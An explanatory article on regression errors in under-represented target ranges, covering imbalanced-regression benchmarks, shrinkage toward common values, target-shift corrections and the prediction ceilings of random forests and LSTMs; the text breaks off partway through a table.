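# Errors of deployed regression models on rare target values

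## What is an under-represented target range?

A regression model is a program that predicts a number from an input, such as a person's age from a photograph, a heart rate from a wristband's readings, or tomorrow's temperature from today's weather. Developers fit the model to examples with known answers, and these examples rarely cover all possible answers equally well. For instance, a collection of face photographs from the web will contain many people around thirty and few toddlers. A model fitted to it tends to predict age well for people around thirty but badly for toddlers, often much worse than its average error would suggest.

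An under-represented target range is an interval of values with too few training examples for the accuracy that users need there, such as ages 0 to 6 for a model that estimates age from photographs. A range with few examples doesn't qualify if users don't need accuracy there, for example because nobody will ever give the model a photograph of a child that young.

### Estimating age from a photograph

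Estimating age from faces is a convenient example because it is a real technology with public tests. NIST, the US standards agency, runs an ongoing evaluation of this software. In its 2014 report, the best algorithm came within five years of the true age for 67% of people in a database of six million images.

The photograph is the *input* and the age is the *target*, the number the model has to predict. The target's true value is the age on the birth certificate. In most applications, the true value becomes known only later, when somebody measures it. A regression target lies on a continuous scale, while a classifier picks from a list of categories (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023, *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*).

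Developers start from a *training set*, a large number of photographs paired with true ages. They also choose a *loss*, a formula that turns the gap between prediction and truth into a penalty. With an absolute loss a miss of ten years costs ten, and with a squared loss it costs a hundred. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, usually millions of them, until the average loss over the training set is small. The developers then score the model on a *test set*, which consists of photographs they kept out of training. The usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap:

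$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i-\hat y_i|$$

where $y_i$ is the true age in photograph $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the predicted one. Suppose a test set has three people aged 30, 34 and 3, and the model's predictions are 32, 33 and 24. The errors are 2, 1 and 21 years, and the MAE is 8, which describes none of the three.

Real training sets can be very uneven. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) started with IMDB-WIKI, a public collection of about 523,000 face images from the film site IMDB and from Wikipedia. They removed the poor images and kept 191,509 for training. When these are sorted by age into one-year bins, the fullest bin holds 7,149 images and the emptiest holds one. An even spread would put about a thousand in each. *More Data or Better Algorithms* (2025) notes that adults dominate the collection, while infants and elderly people are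 severely under-represented.

The bins of the IMDB-WIKI-DIR benchmark run from age 0 to age 186. Nobody has lived to 186, so some of the few examples at the oldest ages are mislabeled.

Yang and colleagues prepared four other datasets in a similar way:

| Dataset | Target | Bin width | Training examples | Emptiest bin | Fullest bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB-WIKI-DIR | age, 0 to 186 | 1 year | 191,509 | 1 | 7,149 |
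| AgeDB-DIR | age, 0 to 101 | 1 year | 12,208 | 1 | 353 |
| STS-B-DIR | similarity of two sentences, 0 to 5 | 0.1 | 5,249 | 1 | 428 |
| NYUD2-DIR | distance to each point in a room, 0.7 to 10 m | 0.1 m | 50,688 images | 1.13 million pixels | 146 million pixels |
| SHHS-DIR | general health score, 0 to 100 | 1 point | 1,892 | 0 | 275 |

The table shows how much "rare" depends on how values are counted. In the room-distance data, even the emptiest bin has over a million pixels and is rare only relative to the fullest, which has about 130 times as many. The health-score data have some empty bins, but Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* that the score takes only 21 distinct values. With one-point bins, about eighty of the roughly one hundred bins would stay empty however many people joined the study.

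Bin width is a choice, and Yang and colleagues set it to the smallest difference in the target that matters. They call a bin "many-shot" if it holds over 100 training examples, "medium-shot" if it holds 20 to 100, "few-shot" if it holds fewer than 20, and "zero-shot" if it is empty, though they change these cut-offs for some datasets. The terms *common range* and *rare range* are enough for most purposes.

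### Deep imbalanced regression

The field that studies this problem takes its name from the same paper. Yang and colleagues define deep imbalanced regression as learning a continuous target from naturally skewed data, coping with target values that may have no data, and generalising to a test set that is balanced over the whole range. "Deep" refers to deep neural networks, the many-layered models that dominate work on images. Because the test set is balanced, three-year-olds are supposed to count as much as thirty-year-olds at test time, even though they make up a very small share of the training photographs.

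In an older definition, from *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (Branco, Torgo and Ribeiro, 2015), the user supplies a relevance function, $\phi$, which assigns every target value an importance between 0 and 1. For someone forecasting stock returns, $\phi$ might be close to 1 for a crash and close to 0 for a typical day's return. The user also picks a threshold, and every training example with a relevance above it counts as relevant. An imbalance problem exists when relevance varies across the target values, the relevant examples are far fewer than the rest, and the standard criteria for training and scoring ignore relevance.

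Taken literally, the two definitions conflict on the age benchmark. Yang and colleagues treat all ages as equally important, which makes $\phi$ flat, and a flat $\phi$ fails the first condition of the 2015 definition. The conflict is mostly about whether importance is counted per age or per example. An ordinary average weights every *example* equally, so it weights each *age* by how often it occurs. Asking for equal accuracy at all ages therefore already gives rare ages more weight than the average does.

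Unlike the flat approach, the relevance approach requires someone to decide which values matter, and that person can exclude an age of 186. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) argues that any measure of imbalance should depend on relevance. That seems right for a deployed model, where a rare value might be a medical emergency or a typing error. The flat approach is easier to standardise, which is presumably why benchmarks use it.

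### Numbers have neighbours

Researchers studied rare classes long before they studied rare numbers, but applying the earlier methods to age prediction by treating each age as its own class discards information about which ages are close together. If an age model has too few photographs of 32-year-olds, photographs of people aged 31 and 33 supply nearly everything that is missing, whereas extra pictures of bicycles do little to help a classifier that has too few pictures of otters. Two target values with the same small count can therefore be in very different positions, because one may have many examples at nearby values and the other none.

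Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, and the face photographs, limited to ages 0 to 99. They removed examples from both sets so that the 100 classes and the 100 ages had the same pattern of counts. They then trained the same type of network on each set, measured the error for each class and each age on balanced test sets, and calculated the correlation between count and error. A correlation of −1 would mean that error falls in a straight line as the count rises. The correlation was −0.76 for the classes but only −0.47 for the ages.

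They then replaced each age's raw count with a weighted average of the counts around it,

$$\tilde p(y')=\int k(y,y')\,p(y)\,dy$$

where $p(y)$ is the number of training examples at age $y$ and the weight $k(y,y')$ shrinks as the two ages move apart. With these smoothed counts the correlation rose in strength to −0.83. This is one comparison between two datasets, and since the error curve over ages is itself smooth, some of the improvement would probably come from smoothing the counts in almost any sensible way. But the direction is what one would expect if neighbouring ages share information, and it explains why the useful unit is a target *range*. A single empty bin between two full ones is hardly a problem. A whole stretch of thin bins is.

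Regression also differs from classification when a target value has no training examples, because a classifier cannot output a category missing from its training set, while a regression model can predict an age of 32 without a single 32-year-old in the data, since 32 lies on a scale it already uses. How accurate such predictions are depends on where the missing values lie. When Yang and colleagues deleted age ranges from their training photographs, a standard model made larger errors beyond the ends of the remaining data than in the gaps inside it. Gustafsson and colleagues built two versions of a task in which a model counts cells in synthetic microscope images, with 1 to 200 cells in each test image. One training set covers only counts from 50 to 150, leaving out both ends, and the other covers 1 to 50 and 150 to 200, leaving a gap in the middle.

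### Rare inputs, rare targets and changed conditions

Suppose a training set consists of close-up portraits, and somebody submits a photograph of a 35-year-old taken from across a car park. The age is very common, but the input is rare because the face covers only a few pixels. According to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, the results page for NIST's evaluation now highlights MAE by the number of pixels between the eyes, which is a property of the picture rather than the person's age.

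*Data Augmentation for Imbalanced Regression* (2023) formally defines input scarcity without reference to the target. A sample is imbalanced if some region of inputs makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the population of interest, and its share of the sample differs from its population share by more than a proportion $\alpha$. For example, if distant shots make up 10% of the photographs in use but 2% of those in training, their share is off by 80%.

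A sharp, well-lit portrait of a three-year-old can have a *rare target value* even though the photograph is technically unremarkable. Rare target values and unusual inputs can overlap, as they do here, because a toddler's face is also an unusual input. But a ninety-year-old who could pass for seventy has a rare age and produces an ordinary picture. Software can check whether a photograph looks odd before making a prediction, but no check on the photograph alone can establish that the true age is rare.

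Both kinds of scarcity can already exist when training ends. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data in use, and there are several kinds, depending on what differs.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and target stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that developers train on daytime images and then use at night.

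**Target shift** is a change in how often each target value occurs, while the inputs that go with a given value stay the same. *ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the SOFA score, a number that summarises how ill a patient is. Severely ill patients tend to go to large hospitals, so high scores are more common there than in small clinics. Even if patients with a given score present the same way in both places, as target shift assumes, a model from the large hospital may do badly in the clinic. The assumption is most natural when the target causes the input. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a disease that causes the same symptoms in different hospitals but is more common in some than in others.

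**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and target, so that the same input now goes with a different target value. Doctors judge the maturity of a child's skeleton by comparing a hand X-ray with a reference atlas from 1959. *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* reports that the atlas's images came mostly from white, upper-middle-class children in Ohio between 1931 and 1942, and that there is growing evidence that children now develop earlier. *Acceleration of skeletal maturation in Central Europe over the last two decades* also raises doubt about whether the atlas still matches the ages of today's children. If it doesn't, a model that reproduces the atlas perfectly will give some healthy children a bone age above their real age.

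Real cases don't always fit a single category. Gustafsson and colleagues trained models to estimate the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images taken at the end of a contraction, when the volume is small, and tested them on images taken just before a contraction, when it is large. The frequencies of the target values certainly change. But a ventricle that still holds 80 millilitres after contracting probably looks different from one that holds 80 millilitres when full, and if so, the change is not a pure target shift.

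### Failure with no change in the world

A model can do badly in a rare range without any of these shifts. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* shows this with synthetic data whose target values cluster around two points. The experimenters made one cluster progressively rarer while keeping its share the same in the training and test sets. As the imbalance grew, a neural network's predictions fitted the rare cluster worse and worse, until nearly all of them fell in the common one.

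Heart-rate estimation has the same problem. High heart rates are rare in the data because they are rare in life, and most recordings come from people whose bodies are in a normal state. Puetz and colleagues show that predictions get worse during spikes in heart rate, which they regard as the most critical part of the range. This happens even though the patients and sensors haven't changed, because users need accurate predictions across the whole range and the training data are concentrated in the middle.

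Puetz and colleagues call this mismatch an *implicit* target-distribution shift. A user who requires equal accuracy at every heart rate is judging the model as if every heart rate occurred equally often, but the training data follow a different distribution. The same kind of mismatch would arise if the model moved from a large hospital to a small clinic, except that here the second distribution exists only in the user's requirements. The word "shift" is slightly misleading because the incoming data haven't changed, so comparing this month's heart rates with the training set would show no difference.

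## Why do predictions lean toward common values?

Some error on rare target values would remain even with unlimited training data and a perfect training procedure. Several target values are usually possible for a given input, and a model that must give a single number has the lowest average error when it favours the values that were common in training. Its predictions therefore tend to be closer to the average than the true values are, an effect statisticians call *shrinkage*.

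### The best guess from an ambiguous input

Suppose a certain kind of face is equally common among 75-year-olds and 85-year-olds, and never occurs at any other age. If the training set has four 75-year-olds for every 85-year-old, then 80% of the training photographs with such a face show a 75-year-old. The model has to predict a single age, even though nothing in the photograph distinguishes the two.

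With a squared loss the best number is 77, the average age in these photographs. It misses the 75-year-olds by 2 years and the 85-year-olds by 8, so the average penalty is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16. A guess of 80, halfway between the two ages, would cost 25. In general, if $Y$ is the unknown target, $x$ the input and $a$ any guess,

$$E[(Y-a)^2\mid x]=\text{Var}(Y\mid x)+\big(E[Y\mid x]-a\big)^2$$

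The term $\text{Var}(Y\mid x)$ is the spread of target values among cases with the same input, and it does not depend on the guess $a$. The other term is zero only when $a$ equals the *conditional mean* $E[Y\mid x]$, the average target value among those cases.

With an absolute loss, the best number is 75. Raising a guess slightly increases the error for every case below it and reduces the error for every case above it, so raising it helps only while more than half of the cases lie above. The best guess is therefore the *conditional median*, the value with half of the cases on either side. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) also pairs squared error with the mean and absolute error with the median. In this example the median is worse for the rare group, despite its reputation for being robust. The error for the 85-year-olds rises from 8 years to 10, while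 the error for the 75-year-olds falls to zero.

Both guesses combine how well the input fits each target value with how common that value was in training. Bayes' theorem gives the exact combination:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p_{\text{train}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Here $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability of seeing this input when the target is $y$, and $p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is how common $y$ was in training. The face fits both ages equally well, so their weights in the conditional mean depend only on how common each age was in training. If the face were a hundred times more likely at 85 than at 75, the conditional mean would be 84.6 despite the four-to-one imbalance.

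### A worked example with heart rates

Suppose the heart rates of people in a gym class follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 100 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 15. A wristband's reading $x$ is the true heart rate plus random noise, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. For these numbers the conditional mean is

$$E[Y\mid x]=100+\frac{15^2}{15^2+10^2}\,(x-100)\approx 100+0.69\,(x-100)$$

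Real differences in heart rate account for 69% of the variance in the readings, and the other 31% is noise. The best prediction therefore goes only 69% of the way from 100 to the reading.

For people whose true heart rate is 145, the noise averages out over many readings, so their readings average 145 and their predictions average 100 + 0.69 × 45, or about 131. Their predictions are therefore about 14 beats per minute too low on average, but no other way of predicting from the reading would give a lower squared error across the class.

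| True heart rate | How common, relative to 100 | Average prediction | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 1% | 69 | +14 |
| 70 | 14% | 79 | +9 |
| 85 | 61% | 90 | +5 |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 115 | 61% | 110 | −5 |
| 130 | 14% | 121 | −9 |
| 145 | 1% | 131 | −14 |

The average error is zero over the whole class and also among people who share a reading. For example, everyone with a reading of 145 gets a prediction of 131, and their true heart rates average 131. This average is below 145 because the reading could come from someone at 130 with 15 beats of upward noise or someone at 160 with 15 beats of downward noise, and people at 130 outnumber people at 160 by about 400 to 1.

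The prediction is therefore *calibrated*, meaning it equals the average outcome of the cases that received it. The model is right on average for people whose predicted heart rate is 145, but 14 beats per minute too low on average for people whose actual heart rate is 145. There is a separate dispute about which of these groups a fair test should use.

### The slope of predictions on true values

The 69% is a case of a general result. Write $f$ for the conditional-mean prediction. The true value $Y$ is $f$ plus a leftover error, and this error averages zero at every input, so it has no correlation with $f$. It follows that the covariance of $f$ and $Y$ is just the variance of $f$. If one plots predictions against true values and fits a straight line, its slope is

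$$\frac{\text{Cov}(f,Y)}{\text{Var}(Y)}=\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(Y)}=R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. In the gym class the predictions have a variance of 156 and the heart rates a variance of 225, which gives 0.69. With the axes swapped, so that the line runs through true values plotted against predictions, the slope is exactly 1. The same cloud of points looks biased in one plot and unbiased in the other.

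Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the same slope for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model. They write the average error among cases with true value $y$ as

$$E[\hat Y-Y\mid Y=y]=(R^2-1)(y-\mu)$$

where $\hat Y$ is the prediction and $\mu$ the target's mean. The slope itself holds for any distribution, but this formula also needs the average prediction to change in a straight line as the true value changes. Normal distributions meet that condition. If the targets form two clusters, the line is still the best straight summary, but the average prediction can curve around it.

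R squared can be low even for a forecaster who uses everything knowable perfectly. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, and two thirds of that variance is unpredictable. The ideal forecast therefore has an R squared of one third, and when the outcome is 3, it averages only 1.

A related result in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It concerns an ideal conditional-mean forecast, evaluated only on cases in which the outcome exceeded some threshold. The forecast averages over higher and lower outcomes, and the selection removes the lower ones, so the remaining outcomes have a higher average than the forecast. For fixed forecast information, raising the threshold never narrows this gap. In the gym class, predictions average 11 beats too low for heart rates above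 130 and 15 too low for heart rates above 145.

The pattern also appears in real models. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network that predicts how brightly galaxies shine at far-infrared wavelengths. Its mean error is around 0.01 in every wavelength band, negligible next to the variance of the errors. Yet the network underestimates the largest values and overestimates the smallest, most noticeably for dust temperature. The paper attributes this to the part of the true values that is independent of the inputs, and denies that it is a bias. That is fair if bias means an error the network could have avoided given its inputs, but the network still predicts temperatures that are too low for the hottest dust.

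All this concerns an ideal predictor, but a real model can shrink its predictions more than the inputs justify. One check is to compare the slope with the model's R squared on test data. If the average error is zero and the slope is clearly below R squared, the predictions are too close together, and stretching them away from the mean would reduce the squared error.

### More examples or better inputs

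The formula for the gym class doesn't depend on the number of training examples. A model trained on a hundred examples would estimate the 0.69 roughly. One trained on a hundred million would estimate it almost exactly, and would therefore predict 131 for people at 145 as reliably as the formula does.

More informative inputs do reduce the shrinkage. Suppose the wristband takes several readings in quick succession, with independent noise in each, and the model uses their average:

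| Input | Standard deviation of the noise | R squared | Average prediction at 145 | Average error at 145 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reading from a worse sensor | 20 | 0.36 | 116 | −29 |
| One reading | 10 | 0.69 | 131 | −14 |
| Average of four readings | 5 | 0.90 | 140 | −5 |
| Average of nine readings | 3.3 | 0.95 | 143 | −2 |

The independence matters. If the strap is loose and every reading is off by the same amount, averaging nine of them achieves nothing.

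*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) finds the same factor in the fitted coefficients. When a linear model learns from independent inputs that contain measurement noise, the noise multiplies each coefficient by the input's true variance divided by the sum of its true and noise variances. For the wristband, this factor is 225/325, or about 0.69.

The shrinkage factor also depends on how much people's heart rates vary. In a class whose heart rates had a standard deviation of 30, the same wristband with the same noise would give an R squared of 0.90, because real differences would make up more of the variation in the readings. A factor measured in one population therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same sensor.

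Shrinkage also affects research that uses predictions in place of measurements, as when economists sometimes use poverty estimates from satellite images because household surveys are too expensive. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) warns that such predictions pull the averages of the treated and untreated groups toward the overall average, so an aid programme looks less effective than it was, even in a randomised trial. Lee and Chen show that the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by R squared, provided that the part of the prediction unrelated to the true outcome is also unrelated to the treatment. If a new exercise raised heart rates in the gym class by 10 beats, the predictions would rise by only 6.9.

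### When the common values change

The conditional mean depends on how common each value was in training, so it becomes outdated when those frequencies change. Suppose the gym hands the same wristbands to a harder class, where heart rates average 130 and again have a standard deviation of 15. A given heart rate produces the same readings as before, so this is a pure target shift. The old model still pulls its predictions toward 100.

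Bayes' theorem supplies the correction. Under target shift $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in training and in use, so one can write it in terms of either population and set the two expressions equal:

$$\frac{p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

For a given input, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ are constants, so

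$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

The rule multiplies each probability that the training data imply for this input by how much more common the value has become, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The mean of the new distribution is the new best prediction under squared loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the rule in this way for classifiers, and Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, uses it for continuous targets. In the example of the ambiguous face, if 75-year-olds and 85-year-olds become equally common, their probabilities change from 80% and 20% to 50% each, and the best prediction rises from 77 to 80.

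For the gym, the ratio $p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta y}$ with $\beta=30/225\approx 0.133$. Choi shows that when the ratio has this form and the predictive distribution is normal, the correction adds $\beta$ times the variance of that distribution. Among people with the same reading, heart rates have a variance of 69.2, so the correction is 0.133 × 69.2, or about 9 beats. The old model's predictions for the new class are therefore too low by an average of 9 beats at every reading. For a reading of 145, the best prediction rises from 131 to 140.

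The correction removes this average error, but predictions still shrink, now toward 130. In the harder class, the corrected model still predicts about 151 on average for people whose true value is 160.

The same formula applies to the implicit shift that Puetz and colleagues describe, where the world has not changed but the user wants equal accuracy at every heart rate. This is equivalent to making $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ flat. The training frequencies then cancel, and apart from effects at the ends of the scale, the best prediction is the raw reading, which is right on average at every true heart rate. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022) builds this conversion into the training loss. Lee and Chen also get the raw reading, but by forcing the slope of predictions on true values to equal 1.

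In the original class, using the raw reading instead of the conditional mean raises the mean squared error from 69 to 100. The raw reading is more accurate for people with heart rates below about 77 or above about 123, who make up 12% of the class, but less accurate for the other 88%. Only better inputs could improve accuracy for both groups.

### Where the correction fails

The formula assumes that each target value produces the same inputs as it did in training. That is plausible for a disease and its symptoms, but less certain for heart rate and wrist readings at the gym. Harder exercise probably shakes the wrist more, so a heart rate of 130 may come with noisier readings than it did in the easier class, and the formula has no term for that.

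It also requires the full distribution $p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)$, but many regression models output only a single number. Calculating the 9-beat correction requires the variance of 69.2 as well as the prediction of 131.

Users rarely know $p_{\text{new}}(y)$ because the true values arrive late or never. They can try to infer it from the new inputs. If the average reading rises from 100 to 130, the wearers' heart rates have presumably risen too, and a program can look for weights on the training examples that make their inputs resemble the new ones. Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, use this approach to predict the severity of illness in publicly insured hospital patients, for whom few outcomes are recorded. But they point out that unlabelled inputs alone generally don't determine the ratio. Liu and Guo trace the difficulty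 to target values that produce nearly indistinguishable inputs. The ambiguous face is an extreme case, since a new set of such photographs would look the same whatever the mix of 75-year-olds and 85-year-olds. Liu and Guo's proof that the ratio can be recovered assumes that such cases don't occur.

The most serious problem for rare ranges is the division by $p_{\text{train}}(y)$. If a value never occurs in the training population but does occur in the new one, the ratio doesn't exist, so Choi has to assume this never happens. If the value is very rare in the training population, the ratio is huge. In the gym example it is 7 at a heart rate of 130, 55 at 145 and about 400 at 160. A training set of 10,000 people from the original class would contain about 13 with heart rates above 145 and most likely nobody above 160. In the harder class, 16% of people are above 145 and 2% are above 160.

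The arithmetic above is exact only because the example assumes that both distributions are normal, even in the tails. A real model has to estimate those tails from a few people. Liu and Guo note that estimating the two densities separately and then dividing one by the other amplifies the errors where the denominator is near zero.

*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2022) analyses a flexible curve-fitting method that weights each training example by $p_{\text{new}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$. If this ratio never exceeds $W$, then $n$ training examples give roughly the guarantee that $n/W$ examples would give without a shift. With a maximum ratio of 55, for instance, 10,000 examples would be equivalent to about 180. The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no other method can improve on this dependence on $W$ in general.

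Gogolashvili's analysis assumes at first that the ratio is known. If the weights are wrong, the method converges to the conditional mean of a different population, and neither more data nor a more flexible model corrects this error. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the conditional mean stays the same, so a sufficiently flexible model can find it without weights. He tested this difference in a small simulation with one input and 200 training points, repeated 200 times. Under target shift, the average target in the test data was three training standard deviations above the training average. Unweighted models, including those flexible enough to represent the true curve, had clearly higher errors than weighted ones.

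## What do scarce examples and the limits of the model add?

The predictor in the gym-class example knows the true distributions. A real model has to learn from a limited sample, and its structure may rule out the right answer, so its errors in a rare range are usually larger than those of the conditional mean. If $\hat f$ is a model trained on a random sample, its expected squared error at input $x$ is

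$$E[(Y-\hat f(x))^2\mid x]=\text{Var}(Y\mid x)+\big(E[\hat f(x)]-E[Y\mid x]\big)^2+\text{Var}(\hat f(x))$$

where $E[\hat f(x)]$ and $\text{Var}(\hat f(x))$ are taken over all the training sets of that size that the developers might have collected. No model can avoid the term $\text{Var}(Y\mid x)$ with these inputs. The squared term is the gap between the model's typical prediction and the conditional mean, and $\text{Var}(\hat f(x))$ measures how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

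### Noise and influence

Suppose a model predicts heart rate for wristband readings near 145 by averaging the true heart rates of the training examples with such readings. These heart rates have a standard deviation of about 8 beats. An average over 4 examples typically misses the conditional mean by about 4 beats, and an average over 400 by about 0.4. This error can go in either direction, whereas shrinkage always goes toward the middle. Training also adds some randomness, and Puetz and colleagues find that this randomness affects error more in bins with fewer examples.

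A neural network uses the same parameters for every input rather than computing a separate average for each, so fitting common examples can worsen the fit to rare ones, and vice versa. With an absolute loss, every example pulls its prediction up or down equally hard, however large the error, so a group's total pull is proportional to its size. In the IMDB-WIKI training set, the largest one-year age bin therefore has 7,149 times the pull of the smallest. With a squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the error. This helps badly predicted rare examples, but a group that is ten times as rare needs errors ten times as large to have the same total pull.

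The competition matters only if no single setting of the parameters suits both groups. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* that floods are such a case. Water that normally reaches a river through the ground may run off the surface in an extreme storm. A network might therefore need quite different weights to predict floods, and those weights could worsen its predictions for ordinary days. Their experiments could not separate this explanation from others, such as noisy measurements.

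### Effective density

Yang and colleagues call the count smoothed over neighbouring ages the *effective label density*. If the smoothing covers only the two adjacent ages, for example, the effective count at age 32 might be

$$\tilde n_{32}=\tfrac14 n_{31}+\tfrac12 n_{32}+\tfrac14 n_{33}$$

With 400 photographs at age 31, 2 at 32 and 400 at 33, the effective count for age 32 is 201. It would be 2 if the neighbouring ages also had only 2 photographs each.

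Effective density tracks error much more closely than the raw count does, so it is useful for locating large errors. This doesn't show that scarcity causes them, because unavoidable shrinkage produces the same pattern. More training data would not improve the predictor in the gym class example, yet across the seven tabulated heart rates, the correlation between how common a value is and the size of its average error is about −0.97.

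The same caution applies to the sensor data of Puetz and colleagues. In the tasks whose error curves they compare, error rises where training examples are sparse, except when the target is a battery's state of charge, which is the most evenly distributed of these targets. More data might reduce the errors in the other tasks, or the sensors might not provide enough information.

### Features borrowed from common ages

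Most layers of an age-estimation network turn the photograph into a list of numbers, called *features*, and a final function predicts an age from them. Two photographs with identical features get the same prediction, even if the faces are very different.

Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on the IMDB-WIKI photographs and calculated the mean and variance of its features for each age. They measured how similar these statistics were to those at age 30. Between 25 and 35, the similarity stayed within a few percent of its value at 30, as expected of neighbouring ages. But the statistics for ages 0 to 6 were also very similar to those at 30, and age 1 was more similar to 30 than age 17 was. Yang and colleagues conclude that ages with too few photographs take on the feature statistics of the ages with the most.

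If so, that would help explain the large errors for toddlers, since features typical of a 30-year-old lead to a prediction near 30. However, mislabeled photographs could produce the same result. IMDB-WIKI contains impossibly high ages, and if some of the few photographs labeled as age 1 show adults, their features should look adult.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the photographs are not the whole explanation. In the standard network, the features at age 0 resembled those at ages 40 to 80. When Yang and colleagues added a training step that smooths feature statistics across neighbouring ages, the features at age 0 resembled only those at nearby ages. The step imposes some of that similarity directly, which weakens this evidence. But its corrections shrank during training, which suggests that the network was learning better-ordered features by itself. *PRIME*, by Lim, Lee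 and colleagues, imposes the order more explicitly. It spreads reference points evenly through the feature space, in the order of the target values, and trains the network to move each example's features toward the matching point.

### Gaps in the training data

In the experiment where Yang and colleagues deleted whole age ranges from the training photographs, they still tested the network on every age:

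| Ages tested | MAE in years |
| --- | --- |
| Ages with training data | 9.32 |
| Gaps between ages with data | 16.13 |
| Ages beyond the ends of the data | 18.19 |

The error was 73% higher in the interior gaps than where data existed. The missing data may not explain the whole difference, because each row covers different ages and some ages may be harder to judge even with data.

The conditional mean helps explain why errors are worse at the ends of the target range. It is an average of training targets, so it can fall inside a gap but never beyond the highest value. If the training population has nobody between 40 and 50, a face that could belong to a 38-year-old or a 52-year-old still gets a prediction in the forties. If it has nobody over 80, the conditional mean is at most 80 for every face, which underestimates a 90-year-old's age by at least ten years. A model can do better only by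 continuing a trend past the end of its data.

How far a trend can be trusted depends on assumptions about the unseen region. One approach for inputs outside the training range, described in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), assumes that the conditional mean changes no more sharply there than inside the range. Suppose wristband readings in training stop at 140, and the conditional mean never changes by more than 0.8 beats per beat of reading. It must then be within 8 beats of its value at 140 when the reading is 150, and within 16 when the reading is 160. These bounds are guaranteed only if the assumption holds, which the training data can't confirm. The review adds that estimation also becomes difficult inside the range wherever data points are few.

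### Output ceilings

Some models can't continue a trend upward at all. A *regression tree* divides its training examples into groups by a series of conditions on the input, such as whether the wristband reading is above 120. As *A new mixture model for spatiotemporal exceedances with flexible tail dependence* (2026) explains, its prediction for a new case is the average target of the training examples in the matching group, and a *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees. If no training target exceeds $M$, then for a group with targets $y_1,\dots,y_m$

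$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\le\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}M=M$$

Averaging over trees can't raise the prediction above $M$ either, and the highest possible prediction is often lower than $M$. If every group in a tree must contain at least five examples, and the five highest heart rates in its training data are 170, 160, 155, 152 and 150, the tree can't predict more than their average, 157.4.

A model that cannot extrapolate can still be the most accurate one available for ordinary cases. *A machine learning approach to estimating HI deficiency in galaxies* (2026) uses a forest of 300 decision trees to predict how much atomic hydrogen a galaxy contains. The paper notes that the forest cannot extrapolate, but its predictions are closer to the measured values than those of linear models.

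Neural networks for river flow can have a ceiling for a different reason. Many of them are *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), which process the weather day by day and carry information forward in memory cells. The predicted flow is

$$\hat y=b+\sum_i w_i h_i,\qquad h_i=o_i\tanh(c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the content of memory cell $i$, $o_i$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $w_i$ are constants set during training. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, each $h_i$ does too, and the prediction can never exceed $b+\sum_i|w_i|$, however much it rains.

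Baste and colleagues calculated this ceiling for five LSTMs with 64 memory cells each, trained on ten years of daily records from 196 Swiss catchments (areas of land that each drain into a river). The average ceiling was 73 millimetres of water a day over the catchment's area. The networks therefore could not reproduce some floods in their own training data, which contained 66 days with flows above 73 mm (about 0.01% of the data), including a flow of 183 mm during a flood in August 2005.

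To find out how high the predictions would go in practice, Baste and colleagues replaced the rainfall on very wet days with storms that a given place would expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest prediction was 60 mm, and even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days didn't raise it. They repeated the exercise with larger networks and with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM only sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model:

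| Model and training data | Highest flow in training (mm/day) | Calculated ceiling | Highest prediction |
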